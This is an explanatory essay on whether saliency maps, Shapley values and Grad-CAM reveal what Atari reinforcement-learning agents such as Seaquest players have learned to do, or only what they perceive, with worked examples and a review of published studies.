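# Can saliency maps show what an agent has learned to do, or only what it perceives?

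## Agents, policies and saliency maps

In the Atari 2600 game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots at sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. A bar at the bottom of the screen shows how much oxygen is left, and the submarine blows up if the player does not surface before it runs out. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program (an "agent") learns from rewards which actions to take, have trained agents on Seaquest since at least 2013, and some have used the game to try out saliency maps. A saliency map is a heat map over an image that scores how much each region affects a chosen output of a neural network. A map that highlights the oxygen bar does not prove that the agent has learned to come up for air, because its network can respond strongly to the bar while the submarine stays down until it explodes.

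The rules make surfacing hard to learn. The Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* documentation lists eighteen actions: doing nothing, firing, moving in any of eight directions, and each of those moves combined with firing. Points are the only reward. At the start of the game, a shark (most researchers write "fish") or an enemy submarine is worth 20 points and a rescued diver 50, and both amounts grow during play. Surfacing refills the oxygen. With six divers aboard, it also earns a bonus, which is larger the more oxygen is left. With fewer than six, the player loses one diver. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) adds that a player who surfaces with no diver loses a life. A submarine that is low on oxygen and has no diver must therefore find one before it surfaces.

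### How an agent learns to play

At each step the agent receives a state, picks an action and gets a reward. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the state was the last four frames the agent had seen, shrunk and converted to greyscale, because a single frame doesn't show things like which way a shark is swimming. The agent picked a new action every fourth frame, or about fifteen times a second when the game ran at 60 frames a second. The reward was the change in score, but during training the researchers counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so a diver worth hundreds of points counted the same as a shark.

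An agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize reward over the whole game. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The total from now on is then r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ….

Three quantities describe what an agent can expect from this total. The state value, V(s), is the future reward expected from state s under the agent's policy. Mnih and colleagues plotted their agent's estimate of V(s) over 30 frames of Seaquest. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared on the left, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back to roughly its old level once the enemy was gone. The action value, Q(s,a), is the future reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage,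 A(s,a), is Q(s,a) minus V(s). It measures how much better or worse action a is than the policy's average in that state.

Suppose an agent has only three actions, and in some state it fires half of the time, moves up a quarter of the time and moves down a quarter of the time. If firing is worth 8 in future reward and each move is worth 4, then V is 6 (0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 4). The advantage of firing is 2, and the advantage of either move is −2.

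Most of the Atari agents that researchers have studied with saliency maps are either value-based or actor-critic. A value-based agent learns Q and derives its policy from it. Mnih and colleagues' deep Q-network (DQN) takes the state as input and outputs one value per action, or eighteen values in Seaquest. The agent takes the action with the highest value, apart from a small share of random moves. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) splits the later layers of this network into one stream that estimates V(s) and another that estimates the advantage of each action, then combines their outputs into action values.

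An actor-critic agent outputs its policy directly. The version in Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, typically uses one network with shared layers and two outputs. The actor outputs a probability for each action, and the critic outputs an estimate of V(s). Training uses the critic's estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The trained agent needs only the actor to choose actions.

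None of this guarantees that an agent learns to surface. The first DQN averaged 1,705 points in Seaquest, against 28,010 for an expert human player, and its developers attributed the gap to the need for a strategy that extends over long periods. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) makes the same point about surfacing, which depends on a long-term reward that agents do not easily learn. Shooting a shark earns points immediately, while heading for the surface earns none on the way up, and its main benefit is that the agent can keep playing.

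### From a heat map to a claim about behaviour

There are three main kinds of saliency map. Gradient maps measure how strongly the chosen output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. Perturbation maps measure how much the output changes when parts of the input are blurred, covered or removed. Attention maps show attention weights, the numbers some networks compute to set how much each part of the input contributes to a later step.

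Researchers still use saliency maps on agents much as they did at first. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they typically take one trained agent, compute maps for a few state-action pairs, and interpret the agent's strategy by eye. *Action Q-Transformer* (2023) contains a typical example from the game Seaquest. In the part of the network that estimates state value, attention fell on the oxygen gauge only when oxygen was running out, and the paper infers that the agent correctly recognises the need to replenish it. That may well be true, but the same attention pattern would also appear if the network had learned only that an empty gauge comes before the end of the game.

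Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) write in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent that has learned to recognise features has not necessarily learned how to behave. The maps for one Seaquest agent marked the oxygen bar, although the agent had never learned to surface. In their words, "it has not learned what to do about it." They also say that an agent can recognise the fish without knowing to avoid them. Zahavy and colleagues had earlier reported a similar case, in which a map showed the network responding clearly to a diver, but the agent fired at the diver as if at an enemy.

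In these cases, the map may be right about the output it describes. Problems arise when the reader uses it to make a claim about what the agent does. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed the literature in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* and found that such claims are often so vague that no observation could count against them.

### Four claims about the oxygen bar

"The agent has learned about oxygen" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. Most of the tests below require an intervention, which means changing the game state, the input or the network to see the effect.

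| Claim | What it means for the oxygen bar | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The network's internal activity, or some output, varies reliably with the oxygen level | Over many states, the activity separates low oxygen from high, and it still does so when only the bar differs |
| Effect on state value | V(s) changes with the oxygen level | The value estimate moves when an experimenter redraws the bar and leaves the rest of the screen alone |
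| Action relevance | Changing the oxygen level changes which action the agent prefers or takes | The redrawn bar puts a different action at the top of the action values or probabilities |
| Learned behaviour | Across many states, the agent surfaces when oxygen is low | In play from many depths, with and without divers and enemies nearby, the agent goes up when the experimenter lowers the oxygen and otherwise stays down |

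Zahavy and colleagues offer some evidence on all four for a single DQN, though they mostly observed the network and did not intervene on the oxygen. For recognition, they recorded the activity of its last hidden layer, 512 numbers per state, over 120,000 game states, and plotted the states so that those with similar activity lay close together. States with low oxygen gathered in their own regions, as did states with a diver aboard. This is good evidence that the network's activity carries information about the oxygen level. It is still unclear whether the network gets this information from the oxygen bar, because oxygen falls at a constant rate and so changes along with anything else that changes during a dive. For instance, the score climbs during a dive, and maps from the same study suggest that DQNs base their value estimates partly on the score digits. Redrawing the bar and leaving the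 rest of the screen unchanged would settle whether the bar is responsible.

The same DQN's value estimates correlated highly with the remaining oxygen and with the number of enemies on the screen, but they did not rise when the submarine was close to refuelling. An effect on value is weak evidence of good behaviour because V is the reward expected under the agent's own policy. An almost empty oxygen bar should lower V more for an agent that never surfaces, since its game is about to end, than for one that surfaces reliably. A strong response of V to the oxygen bar is therefore at least as consistent with a failure to learn to surface as with success.

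A fall in V can also leave the choice of action unchanged. In the example with three actions, suppose an emptier bar lowers every action value by 3, so that firing is worth 5 and each move is worth 1. With the same policy, V drops from 6 to 3, but the advantages are still 2, −2 and −2, and firing is still the best action by the same margin. The bar is relevant to the choice of action only if it changes the action values relative to each other by enough to make a different action the best.

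An agent can pass the test for action relevance without having learned to manage its oxygen. If it fired to the left when the bar was full and to the right when the bar was nearly empty, it would pass and still run out of air. To say that an agent has learned a behaviour is to claim that it regularly takes the right action across many states. Here the DQN did rather better than its value estimates suggest. Zahavy and colleagues traced its path through the game and found that, with a diver aboard, it usually kept shooting until its oxygen reached a critical level, then surfaced to refill. With no diver, it climbed to just below the surface as its oxygen fell and stayed there, still shooting. It had apparently learned that surfacing without a diver loses a life, but not that it should collect a diver first. They judge the refuelling imperfect too, because in one group of states the submarine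 surfaced before using the oxygen it had.

Seeing the submarine surface also doesn't establish that the agent is responding to the oxygen level. An agent that surfaced every time it picked up a diver would seldom run short of oxygen, even if it never used the oxygen bar. To attribute the surfacing to the oxygen level, the experimenter has to vary that level independently of the divers.

The claims do not form a sequence in which each one requires all those before it. If an agent's surfacing depends on the bar, the agent must recognize the bar, and the bar must be relevant to its actions. But the bar need not affect the agent's estimate of state value, because in an actor-critic agent the action probabilities could depend on the bar while the value output hardly changes.

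### Why image classifiers hardly face this problem

Saliency maps began as a way to explain image classifiers, for which there is little difference between what a network perceives and what it has learned to do. A classifier takes in a picture and outputs a label, and it has no further behaviour that might fail to follow from that label. If a region of the picture raises the score for "shark" enough to make "shark" the winning label, that region has affected everything the classifier does. The map may still be unfaithful to the network, or the network may have picked up on the water instead of the animal.

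An agent's output is one step in a course of action. In presenting the DQN, Mnih and colleagues contrast supervised learning (training on examples with known answers, as with most classifiers), where input and target are directly linked, with reinforcement learning, where a reward can come thousands of steps after the action that earned it. For example, an agent that comes up for air in a game makes many choices in a row, and no single "up" is the behaviour, since the same move might also serve to dodge a shark.

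Screens that look alike can also require opposite actions. In an example from Zahavy and colleagues, a few pixels show whether a diver is aboard, and surfacing fills the oxygen tank if there is one but costs a life if there isn't. They contrast this with other machine learning problems, where similar inputs usually require similar outputs. A saliency map that marks the oxygen bar in both states can look much the same, although the agent should surface in only one of them.

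In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) divide what one might explain about an agent into behaviour, outcomes and predictions. For the oxygen bar, the choice to go up is behaviour, whether the submarine gets its air is an outcome, and V(s) is a prediction. They argue that earlier work using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing credit among features, often left unclear which of these it explained. They also argue that it never explained outcomes, which are perhaps what most distinguishes agents from supervised models.

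Saliency maps also differ in scope from claims about a policy. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of play or a single action in a given situation. A saliency map covers one state at a time, while a claim about the policy, such as "The agent surfaces when oxygen is low", also covers states that the agent has not yet reached.

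## Valuing a state and choosing an action

A saliency map depends on which output of the network it describes. For an Atari agent, that output could be the state value, the action value of firing, or the probability of moving up. Each output gives a different map of the same screen, and a reader can't tell from the map alone which one the researcher chose.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made two maps for each frame of an actor-critic agent's play. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and recorded how much this changed the actor's outputs and the critic's value estimate. Both outputs came from the same network, but the regions that affected them most were very different. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break through a wall of bricks, the trained agent's actor map marked the ball and the paddle,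 while its critic map marked the upper left corner, where the agent tunnels through the wall to score quickly. A reader who mistook the critic's map for the actor's would think that the agent decides how to move the paddle by looking at the wall.

### The part of an action value that all actions share

A value-based agent such as a DQN has no separate critic, so a map of its output mixes the two things together. Rearranging the definition of the advantage gives

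Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a).

Let x be the brightness of a pixel, or any other feature of the state. The gradient with respect to x, which is the rate at which the output changes as x changes, splits in the same way:

∂Q(s,a)/∂x = ∂V(s)/∂x + ∂A(s,a)/∂x.

The V term does not depend on the action. In Seaquest, it is the same for all eighteen actions, so it cancels when one action is compared with another:

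∂Q(s,a)/∂x − ∂Q(s,b)/∂x = ∂A(s,a)/∂x − ∂A(s,b)/∂x.

Only the differences between action values affect the agent's choice, but a map of Q(s,a) includes the V term in full.

For an agent that always takes the highest-valued action, the overlap is complete. Wang and colleagues point out that V(s) then equals the action value of the chosen action, whose advantage is zero. As long as a tiny change in the image leaves the same action on top, the gradient of the chosen action's value is therefore the gradient of V. A map of "the action the agent chose" is in this case just a map of the state value. (A DQN that makes a few random moves comes close to this.)

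Figures from Seaquest show how easily a feature that affects the value of a state could be mistaken for one that affects the choice of action. Wang and colleagues trained an agent with an improved version of DQN and found that the best action beat the second best by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value, V, was about 15. A feature that raised every action value by 1 would have an effect 25 times as large as that gap without changing the agent's choice. These figures do not show how much of the brightness in any particular map comes from V, because a large value need not have a large gradient.

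If the output is Q(s,a), a map computed for one named action, as in Grad-CAM, still reflects the part of the value that all actions share. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) introduces SARFA partly to discount features that shift all action values about equally. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tests maps separately against action values and advantages for the same reason.

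### Two agents and one oxygen bar

The two agents below are hypothetical examples. Each can only surface or fire. The oxygen level o runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and f runs from 0 (no fish ahead) to 1 (a fish directly ahead).

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Q(surface) | 20o | 14o + 6 |
| Q(fire) | 20o + 1 + 2f | 20o + 1 + 2f |
| Action values at o = 0.2, f = 1 | surface 4, fire 7 | surface 8.8, fire 7 |
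| Action taken | fire | surface |
| Oxygen gradient of the chosen action's value | 20 | 14 |
| Oxygen gradient of Q(surface) − Q(fire) | 0 | −6 |

Agent X never surfaces, because at every oxygen level firing is worth 1 + 2f more than surfacing. Agent Y surfaces whenever 6o + 2f is less than 5, which means any oxygen level below 0.5 when a fish is directly ahead. Yet on a gradient map of the chosen action's value, the oxygen bar is brighter for X than for Y.

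Saliency maps of Q(fire) can't show which agent surfaces either. Q(fire) has the same formula in both agents, so its maps are identical in every state.

The map of the chosen action can also leave out something that affects the choice. Y's value for surfacing does not depend on f, so the fish is dark on the map whenever Y surfaces, even though the presence of a fish can change which action Y chooses. At an oxygen level of 0.6, Y values surfacing at 14.4 and values firing at 13 without a fish and 15 with one, so it surfaces if there is no fish and fires if there is.

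The gradient of Q(surface) − Q(fire) avoids both mistakes. For oxygen it is 0 in X and −6 in Y, and for the fish it is −2 in both. Y's oxygen gradient is negative, so surfacing becomes less attractive relative to firing as the tank fills. A map that shows only the size of the gradient omits this sign, so the oxygen bar would be just as bright for an agent with a gradient of +6, which would favour surfacing more as its tank filled.

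A gradient of this kind measures how fast the preference changes, not whether it changes enough to switch the action. At o = 0.2, Y prefers surfacing by 1.8, so the oxygen level has to rise by 0.3 before Y switches to firing. The gradient predicts this switch exactly because both formulas are straight lines, but it might not in a real network. A real Seaquest agent also chooses among eighteen actions, six of which move the submarine up. Comparing only one of those six with firing could miss an agent that prefers to move up and fire at the same time.

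### The same problem in an agent's probabilities

An actor-critic agent chooses by probabilities, but its outputs can also share a part that has no effect on the choice. The actor produces one raw score for each action, called a logit and written z_a for action a. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

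∂log π(a)/∂x = ∂z_a/∂x − Σ_b π(b) ∂z_b/∂x.

The gradient of log π(a) is the gradient of a's logit minus the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the probability of each action, so any part of the gradient that all the logits share cancels.

The earlier agent fires with probability 0.5 and makes each of its two moves with probability 0.25. If the oxygen gradients of the logits are 2 for firing, −2 for moving up and 0 for the other move, their probability-weighted average is 0.5. Subtracting this average gives the gradients of the log probabilities, which are 1.5, −2.5 and −0.5. Adding ten times the oxygen level to every logit raises the logit gradients to 12, 8 and 10 and their average to 10.5, so the gradients of the log probabilities don't change. The agent behaves exactly as before, but a map of the logit for moving up now gives oxygen a score of 8 instead of −2.

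Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this argument for image classifiers. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the classifier's probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies this idea to the image classifier VGG19. The alteration strongly distorted maps computed from the logits but did not change maps computed from the probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) likewise concludes that two models can behave identically around an image and still have very different logit maps.

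This is evidence about what a logit map can hide, but the distortion in VGG19 was deliberate, so it can't be used to estimate how much the logits of an ordinary trained agent have in common. Logit maps of ordinary classifiers usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret think this is because logit gradients partly reflect what typical images of a class look like, rather than what separates that class from the others. In their experiments, the maps became more structured when training brought the logits closer to a model of what each class's images look like, and less structured when training did the opposite. If they are right, a sensible-looking logit map is weak evidence about how the network decides.

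A saliency map computed from the softmax output compares actions. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes the equivalent map for classifiers as a weighted contrastive explanation, meaning one that explains why the network picked this class over the others. But such maps fade as the agent becomes more certain. When π(a) is close to 1, the weighted average of the actions' gradients is almost entirely a's own gradient, so subtracting that average from a's gradient leaves very little.

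Agent Y shows this effect if we use its action values as logits. At o = 0.2 with a fish ahead, it surfaces with a probability of about 0.86, and the oxygen gradient of log π(surface) is −0.85. With an empty tank and no fish, the probability rises to 0.993 and the gradient shrinks to −0.04, so the oxygen bar almost vanishes from the map when Y most needs air. The oxygen gradient of Q(surface) − Q(fire) is −6 in both states.

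This may be partly why Greydanus and colleagues got sharper maps from logits than from probabilities, and used logits for their actor maps. But their score adds up the squared changes in all the logits, so if blurring a patch raised every logit by the same amount, the patch would look important to the actor even though no probability had changed.

### Separate maps for value and advantage

The dueling network computes V and A in separate streams, so it is a natural place to look for two different maps. Wang and colleagues computed both maps for Enduro, a driving game in which the player must avoid other cars. For the value map, they took the size of the gradient of the value stream's output with respect to each input pixel. For the advantage map, they did the same with the advantage of the highest-ranked action.

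Wang and colleagues show two moments from the game. In the first, no cars were close ahead, and the value map marked the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage map was mostly empty. In the second, a car was immediately in front, and the advantage map marked it. They conclude that the choice of action matters a great deal just before a collision but hardly matters on an empty road.

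A trained dueling agent can choose its actions from the advantage stream alone, so the value stream's response to the horizon does not affect how it steers at that moment. In *Action Q-Transformer*, the part of the network that estimates state value responded to the oxygen gauge, so the gauge is more like the horizon in Enduro than like the car in front.

The advantage map is better evidence about steering, but it covers only two moments and shows only the size of the gradient, not whether the car raises or lowers the top action's estimated advantage. It also doesn't show that moving the car would change what the agent does. Dueling agents averaged 2,258 points on Enduro, against 861 for a human player, so they presumably avoid cars. The maps suggest which part of the screen they use to do so.

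The meaning of "advantage" in these maps also depends on a design choice. Adding an amount to V and subtracting it from every advantage leaves the action values unchanged, so the action values don't determine how to divide them between the streams. Wang and colleagues considered forcing the best action's advantage to be zero, but its gradient would then also be zero and a map of it would be blank. In their experiments, they instead subtracted the average of the advantage outputs from each one because this made training more stable.

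With this version, the value stream estimates the plain average of the action values, whereas V(s) weights each action's value by how often the agent takes that action. In the three-action example, where firing is worth 8 and each move 4, the plain average is 5.33 and V(s) is 6. The advantage of firing is therefore 2.67 in the network and 2 by the usual definition. The gap between firing and moving is 4 either way, so the agent's choices are the same.

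The advantage stream's outputs can share a part that the subtraction removes. A saliency map of one output before the subtraction would include that part, but a map of the difference between two outputs would not.

### Shapley values for actions, predictions and outcomes

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) draws a similar distinction using Shapley values, which divide a total among players according to how much difference each makes. In the paper's example, two parties in a 100-seat parliament have 49 seats each and a third party has 2. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each gets one third of the credit for passing a law.

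When the method explains an agent, the features of the state are the players. Start with no features known, reveal them one at a time, and note how much the number of interest changes when feature i appears. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over every possible order:

φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ].

Here n is the number of features, C runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(C) is the number of interest when only the features in C are known. The meaning of the result depends on v, and Beechey and colleagues define three versions:

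- **Behaviour.** v(C) is the probability that the agent takes a given action, averaged over the states it visits in which the features in C have their present values.
- **Prediction.** v(C) is the value estimate, averaged over the same states.
- **Outcome.** v(C) is the future reward the agent would actually get if it knew only the features in C whenever it was in this state, and acted as usual everywhere else.

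Their 2023 paper shows that a feature can get credit for a prediction even if it doesn't affect what the agent does. In a small grid, going north is the best action in every square. The action value of north is 8 in the two squares farther from the goal and 9 in the two nearer ones, so the average is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the far row lowers the prediction to 8, which gives the row a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent goes north and collects the same reward whether or not it knows its row, so the row gets zero credit for the outcome.

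The reverse happens in tic-tac-toe. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the state value is zero on every board and no square gets any credit for the prediction. On one of these boards, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. Those two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because an agent that couldn't see them might lose, but a map of V would leave them blank.

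A feature can also affect an agent's behaviour without affecting the outcome. Beechey and colleagues imagine a car that turns left at a junction because of a road sign, when turning right would have been just as quick. The sign therefore explains the turn but not the length of the journey.

Agents X and Y allow a comparison of all three. Suppose each spends equal time in four states, with oxygen at 0.2 or 0.8 and with or without a fish ahead. Y surfaces in three of the four and fires only when it has plenty of oxygen and a fish ahead. If neither feature is known, the probability that Y surfaces is 0.75, and learning that oxygen is low raises it to 1. If the fish is already known to be there, learning that oxygen is low raises the probability from 0.5 to 1. Oxygen's credit for the decision to surface is the average of these two increases, 0.25 and 0.5, which is 0.375. The other entries are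 calculated by the same method, assuming that the action values are accurate and the agent does not return to this state.

| Credit to oxygen at o = 0.2, f = 1 | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the action taken) | 0 | 0.375 |
| Outcome (future reward) | 0 | 0.675 |
| Prediction (value estimate) | −6 | −4.875 |

In the prediction row, oxygen again looks more important for the agent that ignores it when choosing an action. The other two rows distinguish the agents.

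These results depend on how the calculation handles features that the agent does not know. In an example from the 2025 paper by Beechey and colleagues, a car passes one sign that points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and another that points left and gives 2 miles. The car follows the arrows, but the arrow and the distance get equal credit for each turn, because at these two signs either one is enough to predict the turn. So credit for behaviour can go to a feature that accompanies the one the agent uses. In Seaquest, the oxygen bar would share credit with anything else on the screen that changes steadily during a dive. The alternative is to fill in each unknown feature as if it were independent of the others. Features that the policy never uses then get no credit, but the calculation may involve states that can't occur, such as a sign that points right and gives 2 miles.

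The outcome version is also limited in a game like Seaquest because it hides a feature only in the state it is explaining. At fifteen actions a second, an agent that missed the oxygen bar once would see it again almost immediately and would probably lose very little reward. The 2023 paper also has a global version, which hides the feature in every state and measures the reward lost over the whole game. This comes closer to testing whether the agent has learned to manage its oxygen, although an agent could also lose reward because it used the bar for something else.

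Computing exact Shapley values requires v for every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Beechey and colleagues put the practical limit at around a 16-square Minesweeper board, which has 65,536 subsets and about 175,000 states. An Atari frame has thousands of pixels. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the exact calculation with trained networks. To explain behaviour, one network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities when some features are missing, and a second learns to output the Shapley values directly, which avoids repeating the whole calculation for each new state. Explaining outcomes takes more work because the method also has to learn how much reward the agent would get after acting on partial information.

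## Gradient maps and Grad-CAM in Seaquest

Shapley values for a whole Atari screen take a lot of computation, while a gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Rosynski and colleagues compared six gradient methods on agents that played Seaquest and Breakout. One of them, Grad-CAM, is action-discriminative, meaning that it computes a map for a chosen action and should give different maps for different actions. They expected it to mark the particular fish the agent was chasing or avoiding, but found no sign that it did.

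### Plain gradients and guided backpropagation

To make a plain gradient map, a researcher runs a frame through the network and picks one output, such as the action value of firing. The chain rule then gives that output's derivative with respect to each layer, from the last back to the pixels. Pixels with larger derivatives appear brighter on the map. An agent that takes in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 of these derivatives. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented such maps for image classifiers, with a separate map for each class.

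Plain gradient maps are usually noisy. They were once the main tool for visualizing game agents, but they were generally poor, which is partly why Greydanus and colleagues developed their blurring method. Rosynski and colleagues cite the same group's further objection that a gradient can describe changes with no physical meaning. In Seaquest, for example, one pixel of a fish never gets a shade brighter while the rest of the fish stays the same.

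*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which gives cleaner maps by changing one step of the backward pass. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes a derivative back only if the unit's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the derivative itself to be positive, a condition that *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) traces to an older method, the deconvnet. Suppose three ReLU units have inputs of 3, −1 and 2, and receive derivatives of −2, 4 and 5 from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes back −2, 0 and 5, and guided backpropagation passes back 0, 0 and 5.

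*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes a variant in which a pixel stands out only if a path of active units with positive derivatives connects it to the output, so far more pixels are zero than on a plain gradient map. Even so, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) calls its guided maps only slightly sharper than its plain ones.

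The cleaner map is no longer the gradient of any output, which makes it less useful for comparing actions. Subtracting one action's plain gradient from another's cancels whatever the two share, but this doesn't work with guided maps, because the second condition can remove different derivatives from each map during the backward pass. Guided maps also tend to look alike whichever output the researcher chooses. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) made guided maps of a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the map for "cat" was nearly identical to the map for "dog".

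### How Grad-CAM works

Grad-CAM uses the network's convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. One filter might respond to the outline of a fish and another to a horizontal edge.

Let A^k_ij be the number at row i and column j of feature map k, and let Z be the number of places in the grid. The output y is the action value of the named action in a value-based agent, or its logit in an actor-critic agent. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a single weight:

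α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij.

This is the effect on y of a small increase in feature map k, averaged over the whole grid. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets any negative total to zero:

L_ij = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A^k_ij ).

The researcher enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the screen and lays it over the frame.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only features that raise the chosen class's score. Without it, the maps sometimes also marked other things in the image. They usually applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, where they expected the best compromise between recognising objects and locating them. Maps from earlier layers of a deep classifier were much worse at distinguishing classes.

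They used "class-discriminative" to mean that the map for a class marks the part of the picture that contains that class. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each marked only that animal. They also showed 43 online workers maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which of the two each map depicted. The workers were right for 44.44% of guided backpropagation maps and 61.23% of Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are made by multiplying the Grad-CAM map and the guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel. The test did not include plain Grad-CAM.

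A cat and a dog occupy different parts of a photograph, so the maps for the two classes can mark different places. Actions don't correspond to objects in this way. In Seaquest, "fire" and "move left and fire" may both depend on the same fish, and no object on the screen represents "up". A method that separates classes well can therefore still fail to separate actions.

A Grad-CAM map also does not have to reflect what the network decided. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered the photograph of the cat and the dog so that the classifier assigned a probability above 99.99% to an airliner and below 10⁻¹⁶ to each animal. The "cat" and "dog" maps still located the animals correctly. The researchers present this as a strength of the method, because the maps remained accurate despite an attack on the classifier. But if the same holds for agents, Grad-CAM could produce a clear map for "surface"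 even when the agent has almost no chance of surfacing.

### Earlier Grad-CAM maps of Atari agents

The first studies of Grad-CAM on Atari agents were fairly favourable. *Visualization of deep reinforcement learning using Grad-CAM* (Joo and Kim, 2019) used it to show which part of the screen a well-trained agent focuses on when it acts. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) reports that the maps generally fell on the more important parts of the screen. This could mean that the maps reveal the agent's reasons, or only that the network detects objects, which make up most of the important parts of an Atari screen.

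A follow-up by the same researchers favours the second reading. In *Determining the Possibility of Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Grad-CAM*, Joo and Kim (2020) trained an agent on DemonAttack, a shooting game, and then gave its network 1,000 screens from each of four other games. The Grad-CAM maps picked out objects surprisingly well in some of these games. Scores for how closely the maps matched the objects ranged from 0.62 in Phoenix to 0.17 in Seaquest. Joo and Kim conclude that the convolutional layers mostly detect objects. A bright enemy on a Phoenix map can't reflect anything the agent has learned about that enemy, because the agent has never played Phoenix.

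In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata made Grad-CAM maps for actor-critic agents in Pong, BeamRider and Seaquest. They computed the maps from the logit of the chosen action and replaced the final ReLU with ELU, which compresses negative values instead of setting them to zero. One of them played an episode of each game to supply the states for the maps, so that the choice of states would not favour any agent's policy.

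Some of the maps matched the agents' behaviour. In Pong, a partly trained agent moved up to meet the ball, and its maps marked the ball. A fully trained agent had found a shot that won every round and retreated to a corner after hitting the ball once.

The maps from BeamRider, a space shooter, were harder to connect with the agent's choice of action. The player starts each level with three torpedoes and fires one by choosing an upward action. The fully trained agent's maps strongly marked the unused torpedoes, even in frames where it chose an action that doesn't fire them. In 300 frames, it chose an upward action 219 times, moved left and fired 67 times, and did something else 14 times. If the torpedoes stay bright whichever action the agent chooses, their brightness can't explain its choice.

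Weitkamp and colleagues judged their maps by eye and left measurement to future work. They found some of the maps hard to interpret. Some in Pong marked almost everything except the ball, and some in BeamRider marked the areas next to the ship and its enemies. They suggest that the BeamRider agent might be working out where enemies will go or which places are safe.

### Six methods on the same agents

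Rosynski and colleagues trained four kinds of agent to play Seaquest. Two were dueling networks, one of them with attention and an LSTM, a memory component that carries information from one step to the next. The other two were A3C actor-critic agents, one with an LSTM and one without. The two agents without an LSTM also played Breakout. The best Seaquest agent was the dueling network with attention and an LSTM, which scored 9,521 points after about 13 million training steps. That is more than five times the first DQN's average but about a third of the human expert's. Most of their results come from this agent.

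They compared plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and two new variants. G1Grad-CAM computes Grad-CAM with guided instead of ordinary gradients, and G2Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the guided backpropagation map. They tried Grad-CAM on all three convolutional layers and got the clearest maps from the first, so they used that layer for most of their Grad-CAM maps.

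| Method | Results in Seaquest |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Important features mixed with a lot of noise |
| Guided backpropagation | Most features, including fish, divers and the oxygen bar, and stable from frame to frame |
| Grad-CAM | Fish and the submarine, but not the oxygen bar or the collected divers |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Unstable, and blank wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero |
| G1Grad-CAM | Nothing visible for the best agent, though it gave the clearest maps of a version saved early in training |
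| G2Grad-CAM | Nothing visible for the best agent |

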